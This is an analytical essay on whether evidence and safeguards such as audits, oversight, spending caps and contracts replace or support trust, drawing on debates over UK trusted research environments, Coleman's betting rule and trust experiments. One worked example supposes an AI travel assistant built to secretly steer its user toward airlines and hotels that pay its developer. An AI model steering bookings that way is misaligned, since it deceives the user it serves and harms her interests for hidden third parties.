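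Kerasidou argues that oversight increases reliance but not trust. She follows Baier in basing trust on good will, so for her a penalty such as a fine can make someone more reliable but no more trustworthy. She still values oversight because it puts participants and research institutions on a more equal footing. But to promote trust, she recommends evidence of integrity, such as an institution's past conduct, its other affiliations and the resources it devotes to ethics. Such evidence gives people good reasons to trust, so more of it should lead to more trust. Her article supports the narrow claim that people don't have to trust where rules actually ensure compliance, but it gives little support to a general rule that evidence reduces the need for trust.

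Graham's 2021 article on sharing medical records with companies is a much better source. Under British guidelines, companies should earn the public's trust, partly because National Health Service (NHS) records may be worth £5 billion a year. In a 2020 UK survey, fewer than a quarter of people were willing to share anonymised medical data with a for-profit company. In a 2016 survey, 59 percent had supported sharing data with companies that do health research, but that question mentioned a purpose many people like.

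Graham thinks the guidelines have the wrong aim. Companies seek profit and have obligations to shareholders, and either can conflict with patients' interests. Even a well-meaning company may misjudge what is good for patients, and patients cannot investigate every company that uses their records. Patients also don't value trust in a company for its own sake, as they do trust in a friend. They want better treatment from the company, and its motives matter much less if it provides that.

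Reliance alone would not be enough either, because a company could reliably misuse data. Graham therefore wants laws and contracts to set what companies may do. An agreement would list the data and the purpose, outsiders would audit the company and publish the results, and a company that broke the terms would lose access or pay a fine. He accepts that some companies will still break the rules. How reliable a system must be depends on what could go wrong, so he would require more reliability from controls on nuclear weapons than from public transport.

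Manzini and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. They suggest that when a trustee, such as a developer, may have competing interests, the relationship should rest on assurances that reduce the need for trust. But Graham's assurances are constraints on the trustee, which are only one of the kinds of evidence that the inverse relationship covers. He thinks other kinds can even have the opposite effect. For example, if a client who has only confidence in her lawyer learns that the lawyer has good motives, trust may replace her confidence.

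Graham also thinks people need trust wherever someone has to exercise judgment. A rule might require companies to train medical algorithms on data representative of the patients who will be treated. Nobody can specify in advance what counts as representative in every case, so somebody has to decide, and the public has to trust whoever does. He would give this task to independent regulators, not companies.

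### The dispute over trusted research environments

In 2022, Graham and three colleagues applied this thinking to "trusted research environments", secure computer systems in which approved researchers study patient records. Researchers log in remotely and do their analysis inside the system. They may take away approved results, such as a table of averages, but not the records. These systems are usually compared to a reference library whose readers cannot borrow the books. Under the older method, researchers received their own copy of the data.

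According to Fitzsimmons (2022), in *Why trusted research environments are not about trust*, organisations such as Genomics England were already using trusted research environments when a government report, the Goldacre Review, recommended them in April 2022 to build public trust. Graham, Milne and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and the Goldacre Review*, reply that these environments instead reduce the need for trust. They welcome the added security but think the report describes it wrongly.

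Graham and colleagues consider each group the public might be trusting. Researchers cannot remove records, so nobody needs to trust them not to. Officials who approve projects no longer have to judge whether an applicant would store the data safely, so the public has less to trust them about. Audits and public reports likewise reduce the need to trust the organisation that runs the system. They also argue that constant monitoring is at odds with trust, as when parents watch a babysitter through hidden cameras. Perhaps the report was referring to a more general trust, in which the public gives an institution wide freedom to use data as it thinks best. Graham and colleagues say the systems lead away from that kind of trust, because everyone involved has less discretion.

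Graham and colleagues' main example is a bank. If your bank buys a better vault, or one that opens only with codes from several managers, your money is safer, but the managers are no more trustworthy. You also no longer need to trust any single manager, because none of them can steal the money alone. They concede that two managers might steal it together, so some need for trust remains. Elsewhere, they write that the research systems remove the need for trust, but the example supports only the weaker claim that the systems reduce it.

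The vault reduces the need to trust individual managers not to steal, but customers depend on the bank for other things too. Banks lend out much of the money they take in, and a vault doesn't protect against bad loans. The vault may also have some bearing on the bank's trustworthiness. If the bank paid for it when no regulator required it, that is some evidence that the bank takes care of its customers' money, though not that its managers are honest.

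Manzini and colleagues cite this article, together with Graham's and Kerasidou's, to support their claim that documentation can largely replace trust in developers. However, the bank vault is a safeguard rather than a document about one, and its second code protects even customers who have never heard of it. A user who reads a developer's account of its safeguards is protected only if the account is true and the safeguards work.

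Affleck, Westaway and two colleagues (2022), all members of a group that advised on releasing NHS data, soon replied in *Trusted research environments are definitely about trust*. They call the argument fundamentally mistaken. They say the systems remove some risks but do not address all of the public's concerns. In their view, the systems also give people evidence for deciding whether to trust the organisations that hold and use their data. This may make trust easier, but people still need it.

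In their blog post *Trusted Research Environment*, Affleck and colleagues explain that a patient may accept that access to her records is secure and still object to who gets it. Their example is the controversy over the American data company Palantir's role in the NHS's data platform in England. In 2021, more than a million people opted out of sharing their data in a single month, after the NHS announced a programme to collect records from family doctors. The government then promised to build a secure research system before collecting any data, but this would have reassured only people whose concern was security.

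Graham and colleagues had already conceded that officials must still decide whether a project is in the public interest, that this may be a matter of trust, and that people may need trust wherever they depend on someone's discretion. Their main disagreement with Affleck and colleagues is about evidence. Graham and colleagues think security and transparency show only that trust is unnecessary in certain respects, whereas Affleck and colleagues think these features help people decide whom to trust.

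Which view is right depends on the feature. A technical barrier that keeps records inside the system reveals little about the officials who run it, but a public list of every project they have approved shows how they have used the discretion they still have. A patient who finds that they have approved only worthwhile projects has some reason to trust their next decision, which a barrier could not have given her. On this point, Affleck and colleagues have the better argument.

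The Edinburgh doctor Edwin Jesudason objected on different grounds in *Troubles with trust*, arguing that in some ways we never know, so trust remains essential. A patient choosing a treatment trusts her doctor, who trusts the laboratory that ran the tests and the researchers who published the evidence. Checking doesn't end the uncertainty, because every check is uncertain too. A test can give a false result, and the person who reads it can make a mistake. This is a good argument against the claim that safeguards remove the need for trust, but not against the claim that they reduce it, since two fallible tests that agree still leave less uncertainty than one.

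Jesudason also argues that knowing more can make people feel more trust. He wants hospitals to film operations routinely for safety, and he quotes the Tirukkural, an ancient Tamil work on ethics, which warns against trusting people without testing them and doubting people who have passed the test. He advises watching surgeons and then trusting them. Even Graham and colleagues could accept part of this, because they allow that on some theories, evidence of trustworthiness makes trust better grounded. They object to people who decide to trust and then keep collecting evidence.

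In *TREs are still not about trust*, their 2023 reply to critics, Graham, Milne and colleagues argue that calling a new system "trusted" begs the question, since nobody can know in advance whether people will trust it, or which people will. They consider the name wishful thinking at best and, at worst, "trustworthiness-signalling", an attempt to persuade people to trust something that has not met the requirements for being trustworthy. The original article also raised the worry that people who think they are trusting a system will expect too much of it. They might assume, for example, that it never shares data with companies, and feel betrayed when it does.

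Neither point about the name "Trusted Research Environment" depends on the idea that assurances replace trust. Affleck and colleagues also dislike the name, because an organisation cannot simply assert trust that people have to give. But they don't like "Secure Research Environment", which Graham and colleagues proposed, because not everyone who uses the data is doing research and the public wants more than security. They prefer "Controlled Access Data Environment", which doesn't imply that people should trust the environment. *Build trust*, a web page from DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, still uses the old name and treats security and transparency as ways to build trust.

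### Disagreements about words and about facts

Suppose a patient lets researchers study her records only because she knows they cannot copy them. Affleck and colleagues would presumably say she trusts the system, while Graham would say she has confidence in it. Kerasidou might say either that the patient relies on it or that she trusts it, depending on whether she thinks the people behind it mean well. Kerasidou similarly says that people take medicines without believing that drug companies wish them well, because they trust the regulatory system, which they think has good will toward society.

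All of these writers could agree about what the patient believes and how much risk she runs, so whether research environments are "about trust" is largely a question about words. The choice of words matters, since people may expect more from something they think they trust, but we couldn't learn which use of "trust" is correct by studying the systems. The claim about AI assistants is also partly about words. Someone who uses "trust" broadly could accept everything that Manzini and colleagues say about the effects of good safeguards, and describe the result as trust that comes more easily.

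Trusted research environments greatly reduce the chance that someone will disclose personal data but do not eliminate it, according to *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data*. The protection may also differ from one environment to another. Sood, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *A UK Specification for Trusted Research Environments* that the environments developed separately over at least a decade and vary widely, which is why the team worked with around 60 organisations on a common baseline specification. A patient who knows only that her data is held in a trusted research environment therefore cannot tell how much she still has to take on trust.

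*A systematic literature review of health consumer attitudes towards secondary use* includes two findings that support Affleck and colleagues, who said that security leaves some public concerns untouched. One is that 20 percent of respondents said commercial organisations could not be trusted to store data safely. The other is that 18 percent thought nobody should profit from their NHS data, even if society might benefit. A secure system could do a lot to address the worry about storage, but it does nothing to address the objection to profit.

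Finally, evidence can show whether learning about a safeguard makes people more trusting. The same review reports that the nature of a safeguard matters less than the trust that comes from knowing there is one. This fits what Jesudason says about the effect of knowing more, although Graham and colleagues could reply that the respondents were describing confidence rather than trust. The finding is also a reason for caution, because people who respond to the mere existence of a safeguard may be as reassured by a weak one as by a strong one.

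## How can the same evidence lower the need for trust and strengthen the grounds for it?

Suppose you hire a company to dredge a harbour and worry that the work will stir up pollution. You could research the company's whole history, take out a large insurance policy and choose the dredging methods yourself. Nickel and Vaesen (2012) describe precautions like these in *Risk and Trust* and point out a puzzle. If trust is a kind of bet, the precautions give you excellent grounds for trusting the company, but it would be just as natural to say that you need to trust it less. Manzini and colleagues make both claims about evidence of safeguards for AI assistants.

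The claims are compatible because the precautions do different things. Research can make you more confident that the company will do the job well. Insurance reduces what you lose if it doesn't. Choosing the methods yourself gives the company less discretion and so fewer opportunities to go wrong.

According to Cook, in *Trust in Society*, the sociologist Carol Heimer makes a similar distinction between reducing uncertainty and reducing vulnerability. One of Heimer's cases is Jane, an underground organisation that helped American women get abortions before Roe v. Wade in 1973. Jane asked its clients afterwards how competent and trustworthy the physicians had been. This reduced uncertainty by making bad physicians easier to avoid, but a woman who ended up with one was just as vulnerable. Insurance reduces vulnerability instead, since it pays out after a failure but doesn't help predict one.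 Limits on discretion, like the two-code bank vault that Graham and colleagues describe, also reduce vulnerability, but by preventing failures rather than compensating for them.

### Coleman's rule

One Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner phoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and asked for £200,000 within half an hour. A shipyard in Amsterdam was refusing to release his ship until he paid for repairs, and a weekend's delay would have cost him at least £20,000. The manager who took the call arranged the payment in a few minutes, without a contract. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from the early 1980s, the American sociologist James Coleman treats this as a clear case of trust, and he thinks the manager faced the same decision as someone placing a bet.

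Let p be the probability that the trustee is trustworthy, G the trustor's gain if he is, and L the trustor's loss if he isn't. A trustor who neither likes nor dislikes risk should go ahead if the expected gain, pG, is larger than the expected loss, (1 − p)L. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)G gives the rule that Coleman repeated in his book *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), which is to depend on the trustee when

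p/(1 − p) > L/G.

Equivalently, p must be greater than L/(L + G). If the shipowner's future business was worth, say, £10,000 to Hambros, the manager had to be more than 95 percent sure of repayment.

Coleman adds that people look for information to move their estimate of p as far as they can from this threshold, in either direction. A banker who learns that a customer is a crook can refuse the loan without worrying about losing good business.

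The rule does not mention a need for trust, but it can be used to measure one in two ways. The need for trust could be the threshold L/(L + G), how sure you have to be before it makes sense to depend on someone. Or it could be the expected loss (1 − p)L, the risk you still carry if you do. Neither Coleman nor Manzini and colleagues define the need for trust in these ways, so the two measures serve only to test the claim.

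Whether evidence lowers the need for trust depends on how that need is measured. If the need is the threshold, evidence about the trustee never lowers it, because the evidence changes p and the threshold does not depend on p. The evidence can only help you meet the threshold. If the need is the expected loss, evidence that raises p also lowers the need, because 1 − p falls as p rises. Under this second measure, the same evidence can both strengthen the grounds for trust and lower the need for it, since a person who becomes more confident that a trustee will perform has less left to accept without proof.

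Expected loss is probably closer to what Manzini and colleagues have in mind. The threshold is also odd in that it falls when the trustor has more to gain. A bank that stood to earn more from the shipowner could reasonably lend to him at a lower p, but it would be strange to say it was leaving less to trust.

### An assistant that books travel

Manzini and colleagues imagine a user who sees her AI assistant as something like a trusted friend who books holidays to suit her tastes, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for privileged access. Invented numbers can illustrate how different safeguards would affect her.

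Say a good booking is worth $20 to her in time and money saved, and a bad one costs her $180. She thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the assistant is trustworthy. Suppose, for simplicity, that trustworthy assistants always book well and untrustworthy ones always book badly. The threshold is 180/(180 + 20), or 0.90, so she should decline. Her expected loss would be 0.15 × $180, or $27, against an expected gain of 0.85 × $20, or $17.

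Now suppose the assistant passes an audit that 95 percent of trustworthy assistants and 30 percent of untrustworthy ones pass. Out of 10,000 assistants like hers, 8,500 would be trustworthy, and 8,075 of those would pass. Of the 1,500 untrustworthy ones, 450 would pass. So 8,075 of the 8,525 that pass are trustworthy, and p rises to about 0.947. This is above the threshold, and her expected loss falls to about $9.50.

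A laxer audit would help her much less. If 90 percent of untrustworthy assistants passed, 1,350 of the 9,425 assistants that passed would be untrustworthy, and p would rise only to about 0.857. She should still decline, even though the assistant has passed an audit that nearly all trustworthy assistants pass.

A spending cap, by contrast, lowers the threshold and leaves p unchanged. Suppose the assistant can't spend more than a small sum without her approval, so a bad booking costs her at most $60, and the cap doesn't prevent any good bookings. The threshold falls to 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75. Because p is still 0.85, she should now use the assistant, although she has learned nothing new about it. Her expected loss is 0.15 × $60, or $9.

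She could also restrict the assistant to a list of companies that she has chosen. Suppose this prevents two thirds of the bad bookings that untrustworthy assistants would have made. Of the 10,000 assistants, 9,500 would then book well, but 1,000 of those would do so only because the list prevented them from booking badly. Coleman describes p both as the chance of receiving the gain and as the probability that the trustee is trustworthy. Here the two differ, since the chance of a good booking is 0.95 while the chance that the assistant is trustworthy is still 0.85.

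| Safeguard | Chance the assistant is trustworthy | Chance of a good booking | Possible loss | Threshold | Expected loss | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.85 | $180 | 0.90 | $27 | No |
| Strict audit, passed | 0.947 | 0.947 | $180 | 0.90 | $9.50 | Yes |
| Lax audit, passed | 0.857 | 0.857 | $180 | 0.90 | $25.80 | No |
| Spending cap | 0.85 | 0.85 | $60 | 0.75 | $9 | Yes |
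| List of companies | 0.85 | 0.95 | $180 | 0.90 | $9 | Yes |

The strict audit, the cap and the list protect her about equally well, but only the audit gives her information about whether the assistant is trustworthy. If the cap or the list ended, her expected loss would return to $27 and she should stop using the assistant. If the audit ended, its result would still be a reason to use the assistant next month, as long as nobody had changed it since.

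Limits on discretion can also reduce an assistant's usefulness more than the table suggests. Like Baier's plumber, an assistant is more useful with some freedom, and one restricted to a short list of companies may miss the best deals. If the list halves the gain from a good booking to $10, the threshold rises to about 0.947, and a 0.95 chance of a good booking is barely enough. Real safeguards also tend to combine these effects. A spending cap, for example, reduces the possible loss by limiting the assistant's discretion.

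Of the 10,000 assistants, 425 trustworthy and 1,050 untrustworthy ones would fail the audit. An assistant that fails therefore has only about a 29 percent chance of being trustworthy, and the expected loss from using it rises to about $128. Evidence thus reduces the need for trust only when it is favourable. Manzini and colleagues allow for this, since they write about evidence that supports the user's expectations, but users do not necessarily need less trust when developers submit to more tests.

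### Evidence that is hard to fake

The two audits differ only in what share of untrustworthy assistants pass, and the user goes ahead only if that share is below about 60 percent. Other evidence likewise counts in a trustee's favour only to the extent that an untrustworthy party would struggle to produce it. A developer's statement that it puts users first is very weak evidence, because a developer that didn't put users first would say the same.

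Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta, whose work Cook also introduces, call this the secondary problem of trust. The primary problem is whether you can trust someone to do something. The secondary problem is whether you can trust the signs that they are trustworthy, since people who plan to cheat have a reason to imitate those signs.

Economists and sociologists study the problem with signalling theory, which deals with actions that reveal something about the people who take them. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give the example of a used-car dealer. A dealer with good cars can afford to offer a three-year guarantee, but one who knows his cars are bad can't. To distinguish honest trustees from dishonest ones, a signal has to cost more than a dishonest trustee would gain by abusing trust, but less than an honest trustee gains by being trusted.

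Paterson (2022), in *Trusting on Another's Say-So*, points out that a guarantee gives a buyer two reasons to buy. A toaster maker would be foolish to promise compensation if it expected the toaster to break, so the promise is some evidence that the toaster is reliable. And if the toaster breaks anyway, the buyer gets her money back. In Coleman's terms, the promise both raises p and reduces L, so a buyer who doubts the maker's claims about quality may still have good reason to buy.

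Suppose the developer of the travel assistant promises to refund $120 of any bad booking. The promise cuts the user's loss to $60, just as the spending cap did. Whether it also raises p depends on what the developer earns from bad bookings. If hotels pay the developer $50 for each customer it steers to them, a dishonest developer would lose $70 on each refund, so the promise is good evidence of honesty. If hotels pay $150, a dishonest developer could refund every customer who complained and still make $30 each time. The user would be equally protected in both cases, but in the second she would have hardly any more reason to think the developer honest.

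Paterson contrasts guaranteeing with vouching, in which a friend who knows someone well stakes her own reputation or friendship on them. If your friend vouches for a cat-sitter named Sam and Sam neglects the cat, your friend will suffer too, but she hasn't promised to compensate you. A vouch therefore raises p but doesn't change L. It can help where no compensation would be enough, as with an irreplaceable heirloom or a risk to your life. Paterson also thinks the reasons a vouch gives can still hold after the voucher has gone, whereas a guarantee is worth little once the guarantor has disappeared.

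Good signals don't always lead to more trust. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran laboratory experiments in the United Kingdom, Russia and Switzerland in which some trustees could expect a longer series of exchanges than others, and so had more to lose by cheating. The researchers expected people to trust more often when trustees could pay to send a signal. Overall, people didn't, and under certain conditions they trusted less. Przepiorka and Diekmann think this happened because many trustees with little to lose were honest anyway. When most people are already honest enough to be worth trusting, a costly signal is hardly needed, and honest people who don't send one may be doubted unfairly.

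### Is trust a bet?

Many philosophers would say that Coleman has described a sensible gamble, not trust. The economist Oliver Williamson agreed. Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, explains that Williamson accepted a calculation much like Coleman's as an explanation of why Hambros lent the money. He therefore thought the word "trust" added nothing, and he called calculative trust "a contradiction in terms".

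Cohen agrees that trust is not a calculation and, much like Hawley, defines it as relying on someone's commitment. Two firms might each do a deal without a contract, one because its partner will make a large profit by doing its part, and the other because its partner has given its word. The deals look the same from outside, but in Cohen's view only the second firm trusts its partner. He still thinks a firm can have calculative reasons for trusting. The Hambros manager might have worked out that the loan was worth the risk and therefore decided to rely on the shipowner's word.

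If Cohen is right, people can still use Coleman's rule to decide when to depend on someone, even though it doesn't define trust. Under the rule, a larger gain or a smaller loss makes it more sensible to use the travel assistant, but neither affects whether the assistant or its developer deserves trust. This is Hieronymi's objection to practical reasons for trusting, and it leaves p as the only part of the rule that could supply grounds for trust. Goodwill theorists would also ask why p is high, and would count the audit in the developer's favour only if it showed something about the developer's motives, for example that the developer had turned down payments from hotels.

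Cohen also says that you trust someone to the degree that you give up safeguards and accept their commitment instead. By this standard, the user trusts less with a spending cap, but she still has to trust the AI with the $60 that the cap leaves at risk. The expected loss measures something close to this remaining need for trust.

Experiments also suggest that trusting someone differs from betting on a roulette wheel. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) asked people how likely a good outcome must be for them to give up a sure payoff for a chance of it. People demanded a higher probability when the outcome depended on a stranger's choice than in an otherwise identical gamble. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) reports the same reluctance in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States.

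Coleman's rule can accommodate this result if L includes the harm of being betrayed. If being cheated would upset the travel user as much as losing another $40, her possible loss is $220 and the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.92. A refund would return some of her money but wouldn't make being cheated any less upsetting. The experiments suggest that counting only the money underestimates what people risk when they depend on others.

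### Unknown probabilities and trustees who adapt

The user of the travel assistant knew that p was 0.85, but people rarely know anything so exact. The Hambros manager described his decision as an equation with one unknown, which was whether the loan would work out. Nickel and Vaesen distinguish risks that we can quantify from uncertainties that we can't. A poker player can calculate the odds of losing with a given hand in a fair game, but would find it much harder to estimate the chance that the game is crooked. The probability that a new AI assistant secretly favours certain hotels is more like the chance of a crooked game.

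Not knowing p makes some safeguards more attractive than others. Suppose the user knows only that p is between 0.80 and 0.95. Without a safeguard, the threshold of 0.90 falls inside that range, so the rule doesn't settle what she should do. With the spending cap, the threshold is 0.75, so she can go ahead wherever p falls in that range. The strict audit would also be enough, because passing it would raise the range to between about 0.93 and 0.98. But she can work that out only if she knows how often untrustworthy assistants pass, and she may be as unsure of that as she is of p. The cap limits her loss to $60 even if all her other estimates are wrong.

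*On the Reliability of Trusting* (James 2001) makes two further criticisms of Coleman's model. One is that it ignores alternatives to trust, such as insurance and monitoring, so a person who doesn't trust can only walk away. Treating each safeguard as an option with its own value easily fixes this. The strict audit is worth about $8 to the user before she knows the result, because she can use the assistant if it passes and decline if it fails. The cap is also worth $8, so if she had to pay for one of them, she should choose the cheaper.

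His other, more serious criticism is that the model takes p as given, although p may depend on the safeguards and on what is at stake. In James's alternative model, a worker is more likely to keep his agreement when his employer monitors him. Nickel and Vaesen give the example of a woman who organises a protest group under a repressive government. If a recruit betrays her, she goes to prison, so L is very large. But the same danger makes p smaller, because recruits need unusual courage to stay loyal and the government has reason to send informers who pretend to be loyal. Unlike in the travel example, she can't work out the loss and the probability separately.

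Safeguards can therefore affect p in ways that a simple calculation leaves out, and the effect may be helpful. Heimer describes distrust as a strategy for limiting the worst that can happen, but she thinks measures based on it can eventually lead to trust, because they let people take small risks and collect information. The travel user would have declined without the cap and learned nothing more about the assistant. Now she can try a few bookings, though she will have to ask whether the assistant would book as well with more of her money.

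## Does checking on someone undermine trust in them?

The user who caps her travel assistant's spending could also read every booking before it goes through. Unlike the cap, this would give her information about the assistant. Yet many philosophers and economists think such checking is bad for trust. The conceptual claim is that checking on someone is incompatible with trusting them. The causal claim is that checking makes trustees behave worse, or makes the people who depend on them less willing to trust them later.

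The conceptual claim is about what counts as trust, so no experiment could refute it, and people who care more about being safe than about trusting need not worry about it. The causal claim matters more to the argument about AI assistants, because if monitoring made developers less careful, a user who counted up the safeguards would overestimate how well they protect her.

### Watching the babysitter

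Baier wrote that trust is "a fragile plant" that "may not endure inspection of its roots", even if they were healthy before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes the remark, illustrates it with someone who trusts a driver to go straight home after work and then secretly follows the car the whole way. He seems to have stopped trusting the driver, even if the driver never takes a wrong turn. A single glance out of the window would not end his trust. Faulkner says only that "too much reflection" can undermine trust, and it is hard to say how much is too much.

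Graham and colleagues give the example of a parent who watches a babysitter through hidden cameras. Every quiet hour adds to the evidence that the babysitter is competent and willing, and soon the parent can confidently predict that the child will be fine. Graham and colleagues still find it obvious that the parent does not trust the babysitter. They conclude that trust requires different kinds of reasons from those that justify a prediction.

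Keren's point about precautions offers an explanation, since a parent who thought the babysitter trustworthy would see that as a reason to leave the cameras off. Nguyen's theory also implies that watching is incompatible with trust, because a parent watching the screen is still asking whether the child is all right. Some writers define trust as reliance without monitoring, so monitoring rules out trust by definition. On a risk-assessment view, by contrast, a parent who thought the risk was low could watch all evening and still trust the babysitter.

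Alternatively, the cameras may be a sign of a lack of trust rather than the cause of it. For Hieronymi, someone in doubt already falls short of full trust, whatever she does about it. If the parent doubted the babysitter before switching the cameras on, switching them off would not restore her trust. If she has no doubts, the cameras may not undermine her trust at all. Suppose she looks at the screen only because she misses her son. She sees everything a suspicious parent would see, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't trust the babysitter. Graham and colleagues come close to accepting this when they write that continuous monitoring "suggests" the lack of a robust belief, which leaves open that the person monitoring has that belief.

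It also matters who does the checking. If the babysitter's agency makes surprise visits, the parent may know about them but never think about them. At most, the conceptual claim implies that the agency doesn't trust the babysitter. Most users of AI assistants are in the parent's position, since regulators or auditors usually do any inspecting of the developer's systems. So users could trust a developer that others monitor closely. Graham and colleagues would reply that the monitoring leaves users with less to trust the developer about, but a reduced need for trust doesn't show that monitoring and trust are incompatible.

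### Precautions that leave trust intact

Carter points out that some precautions are clearly compatible with trust. If you lend your car to your teenager for a summer job and take out extra insurance, you can still trust the teenager. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is because insurance limits the damage from a betrayal, whereas following in another car is an attempt to prevent one. By this standard, the travel user can cap the assistant's spending and still trust it with the rest, but she isn't trusting it if she approves every booking.

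The distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite separate the precautions that express distrust from those that don't. Ordinary car insurance pays out no matter who causes the crash, so buying it implies nothing about the teenager. A policy that paid only if the teenager drove drunk would also limit the damage without preventing anything, but the teenager might be hurt to find out about it. A parent who leaves the babysitter a note about a nut allergy makes a disaster less likely without doubting her good will. A precaution seems to express distrust if it wouldn't make sense when you were sure of the other person's motives. Kerasidou gives the example of asking a friend to pick up your post and handing her a contract with a £20 penalty if she doesn't. The friend would infer from the contract that you expected her to let you down.

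Timing may matter too, since Graham and colleagues object only to gathering evidence after the decision to trust. A parent might phone a babysitter's references while deciding whether to trust her, but a parent who phones them after leaving her with the children apparently still hasn't decided.

This works well for a single evening, but if the babysitter comes every Friday, the parent makes a new decision each week, and what she learns about one evening is evidence for the next. Users of AI assistants also face new decisions, because developers keep changing the assistants. An audit of last spring's version may be weak evidence about the current one. Wanting the new version checked doesn't mean a user had stopped trusting the old one.

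### Does enforcement make people less trustworthy?

Some of the most detailed evidence for the causal claim comes from a contract experiment in *More Order with Less Law* (Bohnet, Frey and Huck, 2001), in which 154 people at Berkeley and Harvard played a game in pairs. One player decides whether to enter a contract. If she stays out, both players get 50 cents. If she enters and her partner keeps the contract, both get $1.50. If he breaks it, a card draw decides whether he is liable. If he is liable, she still gets $1.50 and he gets $1.20. If he isn't, she gets 20 cents and he gets $2.50.

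The researchers set the chance of enforcement at 10, 50 or 90 percent. The table shows each player's average payoff from a broken contract, and the results from the first three rounds in the groups whose members changed partners every round.

| Chance of enforcement | Partner's average earnings from breaking the contract | First player's average earnings if he breaks it | How often first players entered | Contracts that partners kept |
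|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.37 | $0.33 | 41 of 81 times | 21 of 41 |
| 50% | $1.85 | $0.85 | 78 of 84 times | 25 of 78 |
| 90% | $1.33 | $1.37 | 42 of 42 times | 36 of 42 |

When the chance of enforcement is 90 percent, breaking a contract doesn't pay, so it hardly matters whether the partner is honest. At 10 percent, breaking it pays very well. A first player who expects her partner to break it should stay out and keep her 50 cents, so she has to judge whether he is honest. At 50 percent, breaking the contract still pays, but she does better by entering even if she is certain he will break it, because half the time she gets the full $1.50 anyway. She has no reason to care whether he is honest, and his honesty only costs him money. Bohnet and colleagues therefore predicted that weak enforcement would gradually make people more trustworthy and medium enforcement would make them less so.

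To test this, the researchers lowered the chance of enforcement to 10 percent in every group for the last six rounds. In the groups with changing partners, the share of contracts kept rose from 41 percent in the fourth round to 77 percent in the ninth, although breaking one still paid much better. Of the 69 partners in these groups, 33 switched from breaking contracts to keeping them, and none switched back. Partners were also more likely to keep a contract the longer their group had played under weak enforcement, and less likely if it had played under medium enforcement.

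The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the result. In the theory, honesty spreads because cautious first players choose honest partners, but in the experiment they met anonymous partners at random and learned only how many contracts the whole group had offered and kept. Weak enforcement also didn't produce much trust. In the ninth round, 35 of the 69 first players offered no contract, and 26 of the 69 pairs made a contract and kept it. Under strong enforcement, the figure had been 36 of 42. Bohnet and colleagues decline to say which policy is better.

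The group that started with strong enforcement shows that people's behavior under supervision can be a poor guide to how they behave when it weakens. In the third round, its partners kept 12 of 14 contracts. In the fourth, with enforcement down to 10 percent, nine first players still entered, and seven of their partners broke the contract. The travel user has good reason to wonder whether her assistant would book as well without the spending cap.

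Controls can also affect people through what they seem to imply. In another type of experiment, an employer can either demand a minimum amount of work or leave the amount to the worker. Some workers do less when the employer sets a minimum, and most of them say they see it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. In the contract game, by contrast, honesty can become less profitable without anyone taking offence. A minimum also gets more work out of people who would otherwise do nothing, so whether the employer gains overall depends on the mix of workers. Kuwabara's *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* lists several more studies in which devices for enforcing cooperation weakened people's own motivation to cooperate.

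Kerasidou reports similar worries from Shapiro and Pettit about organisations and professions. If Shapiro is right that insurance against dishonesty weakens an organisation's self-discipline, a precaution that Carter would consider compatible with trust can still make the organisation less trustworthy. Pettit's fear for professional integrity is about motives. For example, a researcher who used to ask whether a study was right might come to ask only whether the ethics committee will approve it.

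Both worries are plausible, but they rest on argument rather than measurement. The history of medical research gives some reason to doubt that professional integrity does better on its own. Kerasidou recounts that the rules and committees were a response to a long series of scandals, beginning with the Nazi doctors' experiments. She raises the idea of withdrawing some of the rules to protect integrity, but does not recommend it.

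### Does enforcement make people less trusting?

A contract may make someone's character harder to see without changing it. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes an experiment on this by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan, published in 2002. One player has $8 and can keep it or give it to a second player, which triples it to $24. The second player can then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4.

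Some participants heard that the second player had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the second player had rejected it. All of them handed over the money while the contract was in place, but only about 40 percent did so once it was gone. Among participants who never had a contract, about 86 percent handed over the money at the start, and there was no similar fall in the third round. Malhotra and Murnighan think that people with a binding contract attributed the second player's good behaviour to the contract, so two rounds of cooperation did not improve that player's reputation.

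A simpler explanation for part of the fall may be that participants were responding sensibly to bad news about their partner. According to the magazine, they learned that the second player had turned the contract down, which an honest person has little reason to do. Malhotra and Murnighan recommend nonbinding agreements, such as verbal promises, which make each side's expectations clear but leave both free to show good faith.

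Other experiments have produced conflicting results about how people interpret good behaviour under incentives. Terai, Morita and Yamagishi found that most players still trusted a previously cooperative partner in the final game, when defection no longer had consequences. In one group studied by Bohnet and colleagues, eight pairs stayed together for all nine rounds. All eight pairs made a contract and kept it in the eighth round, but no first player entered a contract in the ninth, which they knew was the last. A signed contract is harder to overlook than the prospect of future rounds, which may explain why Malhotra and Murnighan's participants were warier than Terai's. It doesn't explain the result from Bohnet's eight pairs, but that sample is too small to make much of the difference.

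Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2024), in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, found that trust can matter more when enforcement is stronger. Seven employers and ten workers traded in a laboratory market for 15 periods. Employers offered a wage and asked for a level of effort, but workers who accepted could choose how much effort to put in. Beforehand, employers saw real results from earlier sessions. Some saw workers behaving well, which made these employers more trusting, and others saw workers behaving badly.

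The researchers then varied the rules. Under the weakest rules, employers could break their promises about wages, and everyone's identity number changed each period, so nobody could build a record. Trusting employers did no better than distrustful ones. Under the medium rules, wage promises were binding, and trust increased the gains from trade, but only for a while. Under the strong rules, identity numbers also stayed the same, so employers could see how their past workers had performed. Trust now made a large and lasting difference, though a smaller one toward the end of the game.

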